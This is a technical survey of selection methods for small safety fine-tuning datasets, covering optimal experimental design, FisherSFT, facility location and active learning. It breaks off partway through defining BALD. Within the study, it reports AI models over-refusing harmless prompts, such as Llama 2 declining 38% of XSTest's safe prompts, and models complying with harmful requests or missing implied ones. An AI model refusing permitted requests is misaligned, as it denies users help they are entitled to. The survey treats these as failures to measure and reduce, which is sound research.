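# Choosing Which Examples to Use When a Safety Fine-Tuning Budget Is Small

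## The selection problem and what a small budget can buy

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that a developer gives a language model to stop some unwanted behavior, such as explaining how to break into a house. The model has already learned to write from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the developer wants, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make such outputs more likely. Updating every parameter of a large model is expensive, so many developers use the method from *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original parameters and trains only small matrices added to each layer.

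The safety examples often number in the tens, hundreds or low thousands, and the developer picks them from a larger candidate pool. The simplest method is random selection, which draws examples uniformly from the pool. It takes no extra compute and works fairly well, so it is the baseline that any more complex method has to outperform.

Safety data comes in three main forms. A refusal example pairs a harmful request with a response that declines it. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model. It needs a forget set, which contains that data, and a retain set, which contains data on which the model should perform as well as before. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one, and training pushes the model toward responses like the better one.

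The scarce resource differs from project to project. For preference pairs, it is usually human labels, since somebody has to read both responses. For refusal examples, it may be the written responses. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, hired a professional writer because answers written by one of the researchers gave poor results. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, got safe responses more cheaply by having GPT-3.5 write them and then reviewing them by hand.

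The number of training examples may need to be limited even when examples are free. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that too many safety examples made their model decline harmless requests. Training compute is often the smallest expense. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model for five passes over 1,000 refusal examples in about ten minutes on eight H200 graphics processors.

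The kind of budget also restricts the choice of method. A selection rule can use finished responses if the pool already contains them, but if the budget pays for writing the responses, the rule can use only the prompts and the current model's behavior on them.

### The problem stated formally

Let $P$ be the candidate pool and $k$ the budget, counted here in training examples. The developer chooses a subset $S$ of $k$ examples and trains on it, perhaps mixed with other data, which produces a model $\theta(S)$. Let $Q$ be the distribution of prompts that the model will meet once people use it, and let $h(x,y)$ equal 1 if $y$ is a harmful response to prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. The developer wants to solve

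$$\min_{S \subseteq P,\ |S|=k} \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \theta(S)(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,h(x,y)\,]$$

subject to

$$C_0 - C(S) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R(S) \le \rho .$$

$C_0$ is the model's performance on unrelated tasks before safety training and $C(S)$ is its performance afterwards, so the first constraint caps the capability loss at $\varepsilon$. $R(S)$ is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, and the second constraint caps it at $\rho$. Without the second constraint, a model that refuses everything would count as a solution, because it never causes harm.

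Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a concrete version of the selection problem in *DataRx*. They choose $K$ examples from a public safety dataset and mix them into the task data before fine-tuning.

Choosing safety examples to add is different from filtering unsafe items out of task data. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) filter out whole examples, while *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filters out single tokens (words or pieces of words).

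Nobody can compute the objective or the constraints before training. The distribution $Q$ covers future prompts, some of which will come from people looking for gaps in the safety data. Even if a fixed test set replaces $Q$, a developer has to train the model $\theta(S)$ before testing it. Trying every subset is infeasible, because the pool of 2,483 safety examples that Pham and colleagues select from has more than $10^{180}$ subsets of size 100. A developer also cannot test each example alone and add up the results, because a second refusal about lock-picking is worth less when the set already contains one.

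The formula behind SEAL makes the difficulty explicit, although its purpose is filtering. Shen and colleagues give each of $N$ task examples $z_j$ a weight $\sigma_j(\omega)$ and look for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\, z_i^{\text{safe}}\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_j).$$

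The loss $\ell$ is small when the model finds the given response likely. The right-hand part defines $\theta^*$ as the model trained on the weighted data, and the left-hand part scores that model on $M$ safe examples. Strictly, scoring each change to the data weights would require a full new training run. Shen and colleagues avoid this with an approximation that updates the data weights and the model together in small steps. Even an exact solution would only make safe responses likely on one reference set, and that likelihood is a proxy for the harm rate over $Q$.

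Every practical method therefore ranks examples by a proxy, a quantity that can be computed from the pool and the current model. DataRx, for instance, uses the gap in refusal strength between a reference response and the model's own response, measured from the model's internal activity. A sensible proxy can still fail to predict the effect of training, so experiments comparing it with random selection matter more than the argument for it.

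### Measuring harm, over-refusal and capability

The most common measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. A second model usually judges the answers. Huang and colleagues, for example, gave each of their models 1,000 harmful prompts and had a moderation model classify the answers.

Other researchers grade how harmful each answer is. Bianchi and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate human ratings that ran from 0 for no harm to 4 for severe harm, and reported the mean score. Two models can have the same mean score but different attack success rates. Suppose each model answers 100 harmful prompts. Ten of the first model's answers score 4, forty of the second's score 1, and the rest score 0. Both means are 0.4, but a judge that counts any score above 0 as harmful would put the attack success rates at 10% and 40%.

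Judges also make mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues trained their judge only on conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behavior, and it often scored ordinary helpful answers as harmful. A low mean harmfulness score from such a judge therefore partly reflects how often a model refuses.

The standard test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some aim a violent verb at a harmless target (killing a Python process), and some ask for private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions of these with minimal changes, such as killing a person instead of a process. Human annotators labeled each answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusal includes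 answers that decline and then help anyway.

The 2023 results show why the test needs both safe and unsafe prompts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 did best overall, with 6.4% full and 2% partial refusals on the safe prompts and only one lapse on the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to particular words and neglects what the request means. Fine-tuning on a set of refusals full of the word "kill", with no harmless uses of the word alongside them, could teach a model to do this. Training data isn't the only cause, since removing just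 the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals of safe prompts to 14%.

Capability loss appears as lower scores on general benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers and no connection to safety. They range from short yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) to competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Each benchmark can reveal damage only to the skill it tests.

### How far small sets have gone

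Solaiman and Dennison were early to show that a tiny dataset could shift a large model's behavior. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on just 80 questions with carefully written answers. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history and technology. They used a simple form of selection by failure for the other ten, which targeted sensitive subjects on which the model had done badly in a first evaluation.

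Three human raters then scored answers to new sensitive questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position. The average rose from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism and from 2.98 to 3.40 on sexual activity. These gains are modest, but ratings improved in every category, and the effect grew with model size. Measured toxicity also fell. To check whether good prose alone was responsible, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The control models' toxicity was between that of the original models and that of the models trained toward the intended positions. The loss in capability was small. Scores on 12 of 18 tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, and none changed by more than three points.

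Their estimate of the minimum useful size comes from trial runs with the largest model, in which results levelled off at around 60 examples. Those results measured things like punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all. The trials therefore show that 60 examples were enough to teach a format, but they are little evidence of how many are needed to cover the ways a model can cause harm.

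Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *LIMA* for why so few examples might be enough. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style of response to use. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 curated examples, only 13 of which paired a toxic or malicious request with a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit, so the 13 examples seem to have taught it to refuse the obvious cases.

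Zhou and colleagues carefully selected and wrote LIMA's examples for quality and diversity. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues instead took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, and AI judges preferred the resulting models to those trained on LIMA's examples. The comparison concerned general helpfulness rather than safety, but it is a good reason to test any elaborate selection method against a simple one.

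Bianchi and colleagues were the first to systematically study the effect of the number of safety examples. They added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They built the safety examples from randomly chosen questions in a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot. They then fine-tuned three models on each mixture with LoRA and found a similar pattern in all three.

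When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained without safety data, researchers who read 50 of its responses to malicious instructions found 44 harmful. Harm scores began to fall with 100 added safety examples, about 0.5% of the training data, and 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. Benchmark accuracy hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples instead of none, it went from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ and from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

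With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model showed exaggerated caution on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The estimate is rough because there were only 50 prompts (the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way), but exaggerated caution clearly rose as safety data was added. The researchers suspect that their training set lacked harmless requests that look harmful. If so, fixing the problem depends on what the set contains as much as on its size.

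Another experiment supports this. When the safety examples were phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the model complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than it did after training on instructions. The questions gave worse coverage even though the topics and number of examples were the same. Pham and colleagues later used this safety data to compare strategies for selecting 50 to 1,000 examples.

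These early experiments mostly had to teach refusal to models that had little of it. Many developers now start with a model that already refuses, then find that training on their own harmless data has weakened that behavior. Restoring it can take very few examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports full recovery from a single example. Forcing the response to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also cut the attack success rate sharply, with no training. The ability to refuse had evidently survived, and the examples only had to reactivate it. Ten examples are unlikely to do as much for a behavior that the model never learned.

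The reassuring result on capability has not held for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one such model on 1,000 refusal examples, each with a short, fixed piece of reasoning. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. Average accuracy on three hard reasoning benchmarks also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was built from. With 1,000 examples that contained long reasoning instead, average accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

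This doesn't directly contradict Bianchi and colleagues, who mixed their safety examples with 20,000 ordinary ones, trained far fewer parameters and tested mainly short-answer skills. Any of those differences could explain the gap. But even if training on a thousand refusals does no harm to one kind of model, it's not safe to assume the same of another.

Small safety sets can also look more complete than they are if developers test the trained model only on direct requests. *STAR-1* (2025) provides 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a model trained on that set, along with SafePath, another safety-tuned version of the same model. Both responded safely in every case when the text stated the harmful request directly. When the models had to infer the harmful goal from scattered fragments, 45% of the STAR-1 model's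 responses and 18% of SafePath's were unsafe.

A random draw of safety examples doesn't reliably help either. In preliminary experiments for DataRx, Zhang and colleagues mixed random samples from three public safety datasets into the training data for several tasks and models. Safety improved a lot in some combinations, barely changed in others, and got worse in a few.

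## What optimal design theory says about choosing examples

Optimal design theory is the mathematics of deciding which measurements to take, before seeing any results, when an experimenter can take only a few. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the theory back to agricultural trials in the early twentieth century. The theory is attractive for choosing safety data because it scores a set of examples as a whole, so a near-duplicate of an example already in the set adds less to the score.

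### The information matrix

The theory is simplest for linear regression. Each example has a feature vector $x$, a list of $d$ numbers that describes it, and the model assumes that its label is $y = \theta^\top x$ plus random noise. The noise is independent from one example to the next and equally large for all of them. The experimenter chooses the feature vectors, observes the labels and estimates the parameters $\theta$ by least squares. The information matrix of the chosen set $S$ is

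$$M = \sum_{i \in S} x_i x_i^\top .$$

The matrix $M$ is large in directions the examples cover well and small in directions they cover poorly. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction at a new point $z$ has variance $\sigma^2 z^\top M^{-1} z$. The labels don't appear in this formula, so the experimenter can compare two sets of examples before paying for any labels.

For other models, the Fisher information matrix replaces $M$. It is the expected value of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the model's log-probability for the observed label. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, it equals $M/\sigma^2$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a common reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. The theory therefore applies to preference labels too, with $x$ as that difference.

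With fewer examples than features, $M$ has no inverse. The examples carry no information about some directions, and the variance in those directions is infinite. Small safety budgets usually have this problem, since Liu and colleagues report that the feature vectors of LLaMA 7B have 4,096 entries. The standard remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, so that $M = \lambda I + \sum x_i x_i^\top$. This amounts to a weak prior belief about the parameters and keeps every variance finite.

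A pool of three refusal examples, each with two features, is enough to show how the theory works. Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.9, 0.1)$ be two wordings of a lock-picking request, and let $c = (0, 0.6)$ be a request about forging prescriptions.

### Four criteria and an equivalence

A good set of examples makes $M$ large, but a matrix can be large in several senses. The statistician Jack Kiefer gave the main ones letter names in the 1950s. Under each of the four that matter most here, the best examples minimize the quantity in the middle column, where $Q$ is again the distribution of prompts the model will meet.

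| Criterion | Quantity to minimize | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| A-optimality | $\operatorname{tr}(M^{-1})$ | the average accuracy of the individual parameters |
| D-optimality | $\log\det(M^{-1})$ | the total volume of uncertainty about the parameters |
| G-optimality | $\max_z\, z^\top M^{-1} z$ | the worst prediction in a given region |
| V-optimality (or I-optimality) | $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[z^\top M^{-1} z]$ | the average prediction over a target distribution |

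A-optimality and D-optimality can disagree because D-optimality measures proportional improvements. Halving a tiny variance counts as much as halving a huge one under D-optimality, while under A-optimality halving the huge one counts for more. Rescaling the features doesn't change which examples D-optimality selects, which is useful when the features are a network's internal activations and have no natural units. The starting term $\lambda I$ weakens this advantage somewhat, because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the features.

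D-optimality concerns parameters and G-optimality concerns predictions, yet Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that they lead to the same designs. Their theorem describes a design by proportions. Candidate $x_i$ gets a share $\xi_i$ of the measurements, the shares add up to 1, and $M(\xi) = \sum_i \xi_i x_i x_i^\top$. Write $v(x) = x^\top M(\xi)^{-1} x$ for the variance at candidate $x$, leaving out the noise level. Then these three statements are equivalent:

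- $\xi$ maximizes $\det M(\xi)$.
- $\xi$ minimizes the largest $v(x)$ among the candidates.
- The largest $v(x)$ equals $d$, the number of features.

*Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality* (Sagnol, 2014) gives a short, intuitive proof. The average of $v$ over the design, weighted by the shares, is always $d$, because $\sum_i \xi_i x_i^\top M^{-1} x_i = \operatorname{tr}(M^{-1}M) = d$. The largest $v$ therefore can't be below $d$. Moving a small fraction of the budget to candidate $x$ changes the log-determinant at the rate $v(x) - d$. If any candidate had a variance above $d$, moving budget to it would raise the determinant, so the design would not be D-optimal. At the D-optimal design, then, the largest variance equals $d$, its lowest possible value.

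The theorem makes optimality easy to check. If half the measurements go to $a$ and half to $c$, then $M$ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.18, which gives $v(a) = 2$, $v(c) = 2$ and $v(b) \approx 1.68$. None of these exceeds 2, the number of features, so the even split is optimal under both criteria, with no measurements going to $b$.

The theorem is less useful for small budgets, however. Kiefer and Wolfowitz noted that the exact optimum for a fixed number of measurements depends on that number and differs between the two criteria. Rounding the ideal shares to whole measurements makes little difference when there are many measurements. But an optimal design needs at least $d$ distinct points, so 100 feature vectors can't approximate one for 4,096 features. A large share also means repeating a measurement, and while a repeat in a field trial gives a new reading with new noise, a second copy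 of the same refusal example adds no new information.

### Greedy selection

When the number of examples is fixed, the usual approach is to build the set one example at a time. Adding $x$ multiplies the determinant of $M$ by $1 + x^\top M^{-1} x$, so the gain is

$$\log\det(M + xx^\top) - \log\det M = \log\left(1 + x^\top M^{-1} x\right).$$

Greedy D-optimal selection adds the candidate with the largest gain, updates $M$ and repeats. Since $x^\top M^{-1} x$ is the variance of the prediction at $x$, each step picks the candidate whose prediction is most uncertain.

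The update is what prevents redundancy. Take the three refusal examples, a starting matrix $M = 0.1\,I$ and a budget of two.

| Candidate | $1 + x^\top M^{-1}x$ at the start | After $a$ is in the set |
|---|---|---|
| $a = (1, 0)$ | 11 | (chosen) |
| $b = (0.9, 0.1)$ | 9.2 | 1.84 |
| $c = (0, 0.6)$ | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A developer who ranks the candidates once and takes the top two gets $a$ and $b$, the two lock-picking requests. Greedy selection also begins with $a$, which changes the diagonal of $M$ to 1.1 and 0.1. The variance at $b$ drops to $0.81/1.1 + 0.01/0.1 \approx 0.84$, while the variance at $c$ stays at 3.6, so greedy selection takes $c$ next. The determinant of $M$ is 0.506 with $a$ and $c$, compared with 0.202 with $a$ and $b$.

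Greedy selection can miss the best set, but its gain in log-determinant over the starting matrix is at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of examples. This guarantee relies on the log-determinant being submodular, which means that adding an example to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. According to Huan and colleagues, the value must also be zero for the empty set and never fall as the set grows, and the only constraint must be on the number of examples. The guarantee applies to the gain rather than the raw log-determinant, which can be negative. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for submodular functions in general.

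That guarantee is too weak to rule out a redundant pair. The best pair, $a$ and $c$, gains $\log 50.6 \approx 3.92$ over the starting matrix. The redundant pair gains $\log 20.2 \approx 3.01$, or 77% of that, so a method that returned two lock-picking requests and nothing about prescriptions would still satisfy the guarantee. A sharper version uses the function's curvature $\kappa$, which measures how much of an example's value can disappear once all the others are in the set. It guarantees a fraction $(1 - e^{-\kappa})/\kappa$ of the best possible gain. Here $\kappa$ is about 0.75, which raises the guaranteed fraction to 70%, but the redundant pair still meets it. The theorem therefore explains only part of why greedy selection does well in this example.

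The guarantee doesn't extend to A-optimality, which is not submodular in general, but *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (2017) shows that it comes close enough for weaker guarantees to hold. The guarantee also changes when examples differ in cost, as when an expert has to write some of the refusals and a cheap model can write the rest. The natural rule is then to pick the example with the largest gain per dollar. Huan and colleagues report that running both this rule and the ordinary greedy method, then keeping the better set, achieves at least half of the usual guarantee, or about 32% of the optimum.

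### Which criterion suits safety

Harmful requests are a small part of what most models receive, and the worst kinds are rarer still. V-optimality follows the target distribution, so it can neglect them. Suppose 99% of the prompts that matter look like $a$ and 1% look like $c$. These are the variances that the two pairs leave:

| Chosen pair | Variance at $a$ | Variance at $c$ | Average (99% $a$, 1% $c$) |
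|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.54 | 3.40 | 0.57 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

V-optimality selects the two lock-picking examples, because a slightly better prediction on the common request outweighs a much worse one on the rare request. It would select $a$ and $c$ only if prompts like $c$ made up more than about 12% of the target. G-optimality selects $a$ and $c$ however rare those prompts are, because the worst variance is 0.91 with that pair and 3.40 with the lock-picking pair.

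This seems to favor G-optimality, but looking only at the worst case can waste a small budget on outliers. The candidate with the highest variance may be garbled text or a request so strange that nobody will ever send it. The maximum is also taken only over the prompts that the developer has listed, and none of the four criteria covers a kind of harm that is missing from the list.

V-optimality with weights for severity is a sensible compromise. If a failure on $c$ is 20 times as bad as a failure on $a$, the effective weight of $c$ rises from 1% to about 17%, and the criterion then chooses $a$ and $c$. The developer has to state how much worse one harm is than another, which is uncomfortable but better than weighting by traffic alone. The target can also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that the criterion favors examples that bear on over-refusal. When no credible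 target list exists, D-optimality is a reasonable default because it doesn't need one. The equivalence theorem also implies that, at least for large budgets, D-optimality comes close to minimizing the worst-case prediction variance.

### D-optimal selection for language models

Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, applied D-optimal selection to fine-tuning by treating only the last layer of the language model as the thing to estimate. The earlier layers turn the preceding text into a feature vector $x$, and the last layer turns $x$ into a probability for each of the $L$ tokens in the vocabulary. This last step is multinomial logistic regression, a relative of linear regression for choices among many categories. Each token of training text adds the following term to its Fisher information:

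$$\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) \otimes xx^\top .$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The result has $dL$ rows, which is over 100 million when $d$ is about 1,000 and $L$ exceeds 100,000. No selection method can work with a matrix of that size, so Deb and colleagues replace the first factor with a constant lower bound, which leaves the $d \times d$ matrix $\sum xx^\top$, summed over all tokens. Their algorithm starts from the identity matrix and repeatedly adds the sentence whose tokens together raise the log-determinant most. Because the objective is submodular, a sentence's gain can only shrink as others are added, so the algorithm stores old gains and recomputes one only if that sentence could still have the largest gain.

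The simplification throws away the model's confidence. A token that the model considers a coin toss between two options has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and a token that it predicts with 99.9% probability has a variance of about 0.001. In the full Fisher matrix the first would count about 250 times as much, but in FisherSFT they count the same. What remains is a measure of how varied the feature vectors are. (The constant bound can't hold in every direction either, because raising all $L$ token scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

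Deb and colleagues also prove that the error in the estimated token scores shrinks at the rate $dL/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ chosen sentences, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes fixed features, limits on the size of features and parameters, and a sufficiently diverse dataset. At small budgets, the rate is only of theoretical interest. With $d = 1{,}000$, $L = 100{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$, it is about 3 million, while the size limits alone keep the error below about 630 per token.

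In a simulation with a 20-token vocabulary, where the theory's model was exactly right, FisherSFT needed 1,000 sentences to match the worst-case error that the best competing method reached with 2,000. Deb and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on selections from a pool of 10,000 Shakespeare sentences. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' continuations of 100 opening phrases.

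| Sentences selected | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FisherSFT preferred to random selection | 80% | 56% | 60% | 59% | 64% | 74% |

FisherSFT won at every size, but with 100 comparisons the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the results at 200 and 1,000 sentences could be ties. Length may explain some of the advantage. Each added token can only raise the determinant, so the rule tends to favor long sentences, and the comparison matched the number of sentences, not the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues had already found that simply choosing the longest responses works well.

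A later test on larger models found almost no benefit. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same greedy rule as a baseline to select 10% of about 97,500 instruction examples on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the rule scored 55.9 against 55.5 for random selection on Qwen2-7B, and 30.3 against 30.1 on LLaMA2-7B. Differences that small could easily be noise.

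The log-determinant didn't predict which skill would improve. Compared with random selection, the rule took more than twice as much of the code data and a fifth as much of the mathematics, yet Qwen2-7B's score rose from 84.9 to 86.5 on grade-school mathematics and fell on both coding benchmarks. Chang and colleagues got a better average, 58.0 on Qwen2-7B, by penalizing examples whose gradients point against those of the examples already chosen.

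They also observed that the gain from each new example fell to half its initial value within 10 to 30 steps, which suggests that the criterion helps most at small budgets. FisherSFT's 80% win rate with 100 sentences fits this, but its 74% win rate with 5,000 does not.

### One-step design before labeling

FisherSFT scores complete sentences, so it can't help a developer whose budget pays for writing the responses. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose prompts before their responses are written. The procedure runs all the prompts through the original model once and selects $k$ of them together, and the developer then pays for responses to those $k$. Active learning alternates between labeling a batch and retraining the model to choose the next one. Selecting all the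 prompts at once takes much less computation, but the selection can't use what the model would have learned from earlier batches.

Bhatt and colleagues borrowed the idea of designing before labeling, but they didn't test D-optimality or any other classical criterion. They compared four measures of the model's uncertainty and three ways of choosing varied prompts. The most successful was facility location, which maximizes

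$$\sum_{i \in P} \max_{j \in S} w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|^2/\gamma\right),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's last hidden state for prompt $i$. The formula rewards a set in which every prompt in the pool has a close representative. It is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies to it as well. The width $\gamma$ sets how near two prompts must be to count as similar, and it can be chosen without labels by checking that the gains don't flatten out before the budget runs out.

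The pool consisted of 99,000 prompts from FLAN V2, a collection of instruction data, and the model was LLaMA-2 7B with LoRA. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and a sample of BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Prompts labeled | MMLU, random | MMLU, facility location | BBH, random | BBH, facility location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
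| 30,000 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| 45,000 | 46.0 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 41.3 |

With 90,000 random prompts, the model scored 47.8 on MMLU and 40.5 on BBH, so facility location did about as well with half the labels. At 45,000 prompts, facility location also beat random selection on both tests for all four values of $\gamma$ tested.

The other methods were much less reliable. With 20,000 prompts, five of the seven scored below random selection on MMLU. One of them, k-center selection, which tries to leave no prompt far from a chosen one, scored below random on BBH at every budget. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that uncertainty-based methods suffered because they repeatedly picked similar prompts. The same thing happens in the small example when a developer ranks the candidates once and takes $a$ and $b$.

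Two things limit what a safety developer can take from this experiment. Facility location had its weakest results at the smallest budget, which was 20,000 prompts, at least ten times the size of most safety sets. The experiment also didn't measure harmful answers or over-refusal, and neither did the Shakespeare and *SPICE* experiments.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for $M$ treats feature vectors as fixed, but fine-tuning changes them. FisherSFT picks sentences using the features of the original model, then trains all the layers that produce those features. The old features remain a fair description if the updates are small, but after large updates, a set that was optimal for the original model may not be optimal for the new one. Statisticians have the same problem with any nonlinear model, because its Fisher information depends on the unknown parameters. Huan and colleagues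 call designing for one best guess of the parameters a relatively crude approach, and FisherSFT does this with the original model as its guess. A developer can instead train on a first batch and recompute the features before choosing the next, but this requires extra computation that one-step design avoids.

The theory also assumes that the form of the model is right, and its designs can make it impossible to detect when it isn't. For a straight line between $-1$ and $1$, the D-optimal design puts half the measurements at each end and none in the middle. That is the best way to estimate a line, but if the true relation is a curve, we can't detect the curvature from measurements at only two points. A safety set built on the same principle could contain only blatantly harmful and plainly innocent requests, leaving out the ones in between where over-refusal arises, such as the XSTest question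 about killing a Python process.

The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful. When one writer or one model produces all the refusals, they share the same quirks, so a hundred of them carry less information than the formula implies. Correlated noise can also break the submodularity of information-based criteria, in which case the 63% guarantee no longer holds.

The main difficulty is that the theory is about estimating parameters, while safety training is about changing behavior. An experimenter wants to find out unknown labels, whereas a developer already knows the right response to a lock-picking request and wants to know how far the effect of training on it will spread to other requests. That may not require examples that cover every direction of the feature space. The 10 examples that restored refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks* were far too few to estimate thousands of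 parameters, so the lost behavior probably depended on only a few directions. A criterion that weights all directions equally would use most of the example budget on the others. Some versions of design theory target chosen combinations of parameters, but the developer must first find out which combinations control refusal.

The information matrix also doesn't record the direction of a change. Because $(-g)(-g)^\top = gg^\top$, an example that pushes the model toward complying adds exactly as much information as one that pushes equally hard toward refusing. FisherSFT has a similar problem. The feature vector for the first token of a response depends only on the prompt, so that token adds the same amount of information whether the response begins by refusing or by agreeing. FisherSFT also doesn't account for what the model already does, so it can use part of the budget on a request with unusual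 features even when the model has always refused that request.

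## Choosing the prompts on which the model is uncertain or fails

A developer can avoid spending the budget on requests that the model already refuses by first checking how the model handles each candidate. Active learning does this in a loop:

1. Label a small random set of examples and train the model on it.
2. Run the model on every unlabeled example in the pool and give each a score.
3. Pay for labels on a batch of high-scoring examples.
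4. Add the batch to the training set, retrain, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) started with 100 random examples and then requested labels in batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. In safety work, the "label" may be a written refusal or a judgment on whether the current model's response is harmful.

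### Scoring uncertainty

The usual scores come from research on classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose the model gives label $i$ the probability $p_i$. Confidence sampling picks the examples whose most likely label has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the two most likely labels. Entropy sampling picks those with the largest

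$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when every label is equally likely.

These scores can disagree. Take a classifier that predicts which of XSTest's three labels a response will get:

| Prompt | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full refusal | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
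| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.57 |

Margin sampling picks A, because complying and refusing are almost equally likely. The other two pick B, where the probability is more spread out. With only two labels, all three scores rank examples in the same order.

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label, so developers need a substitute for these probabilities. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia et al., 2025) used the model's average loss on the tokens of its own response. This takes only one response per prompt, but it also counts uncertainty about wording. A model that is equally likely to begin with "I'm sorry" or "I can't" gets a higher loss, although it refuses either way. Developers can instead sample many responses to each prompt and have a judge classify them, which takes more compute but measures the outcome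 they care about.

### Disagreement, redundant batches and BADGE

Some prompts are uncertain because they are ambiguous, and more training data won't change that. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that leaves out this kind of uncertainty. They called it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD:

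$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\big].$$

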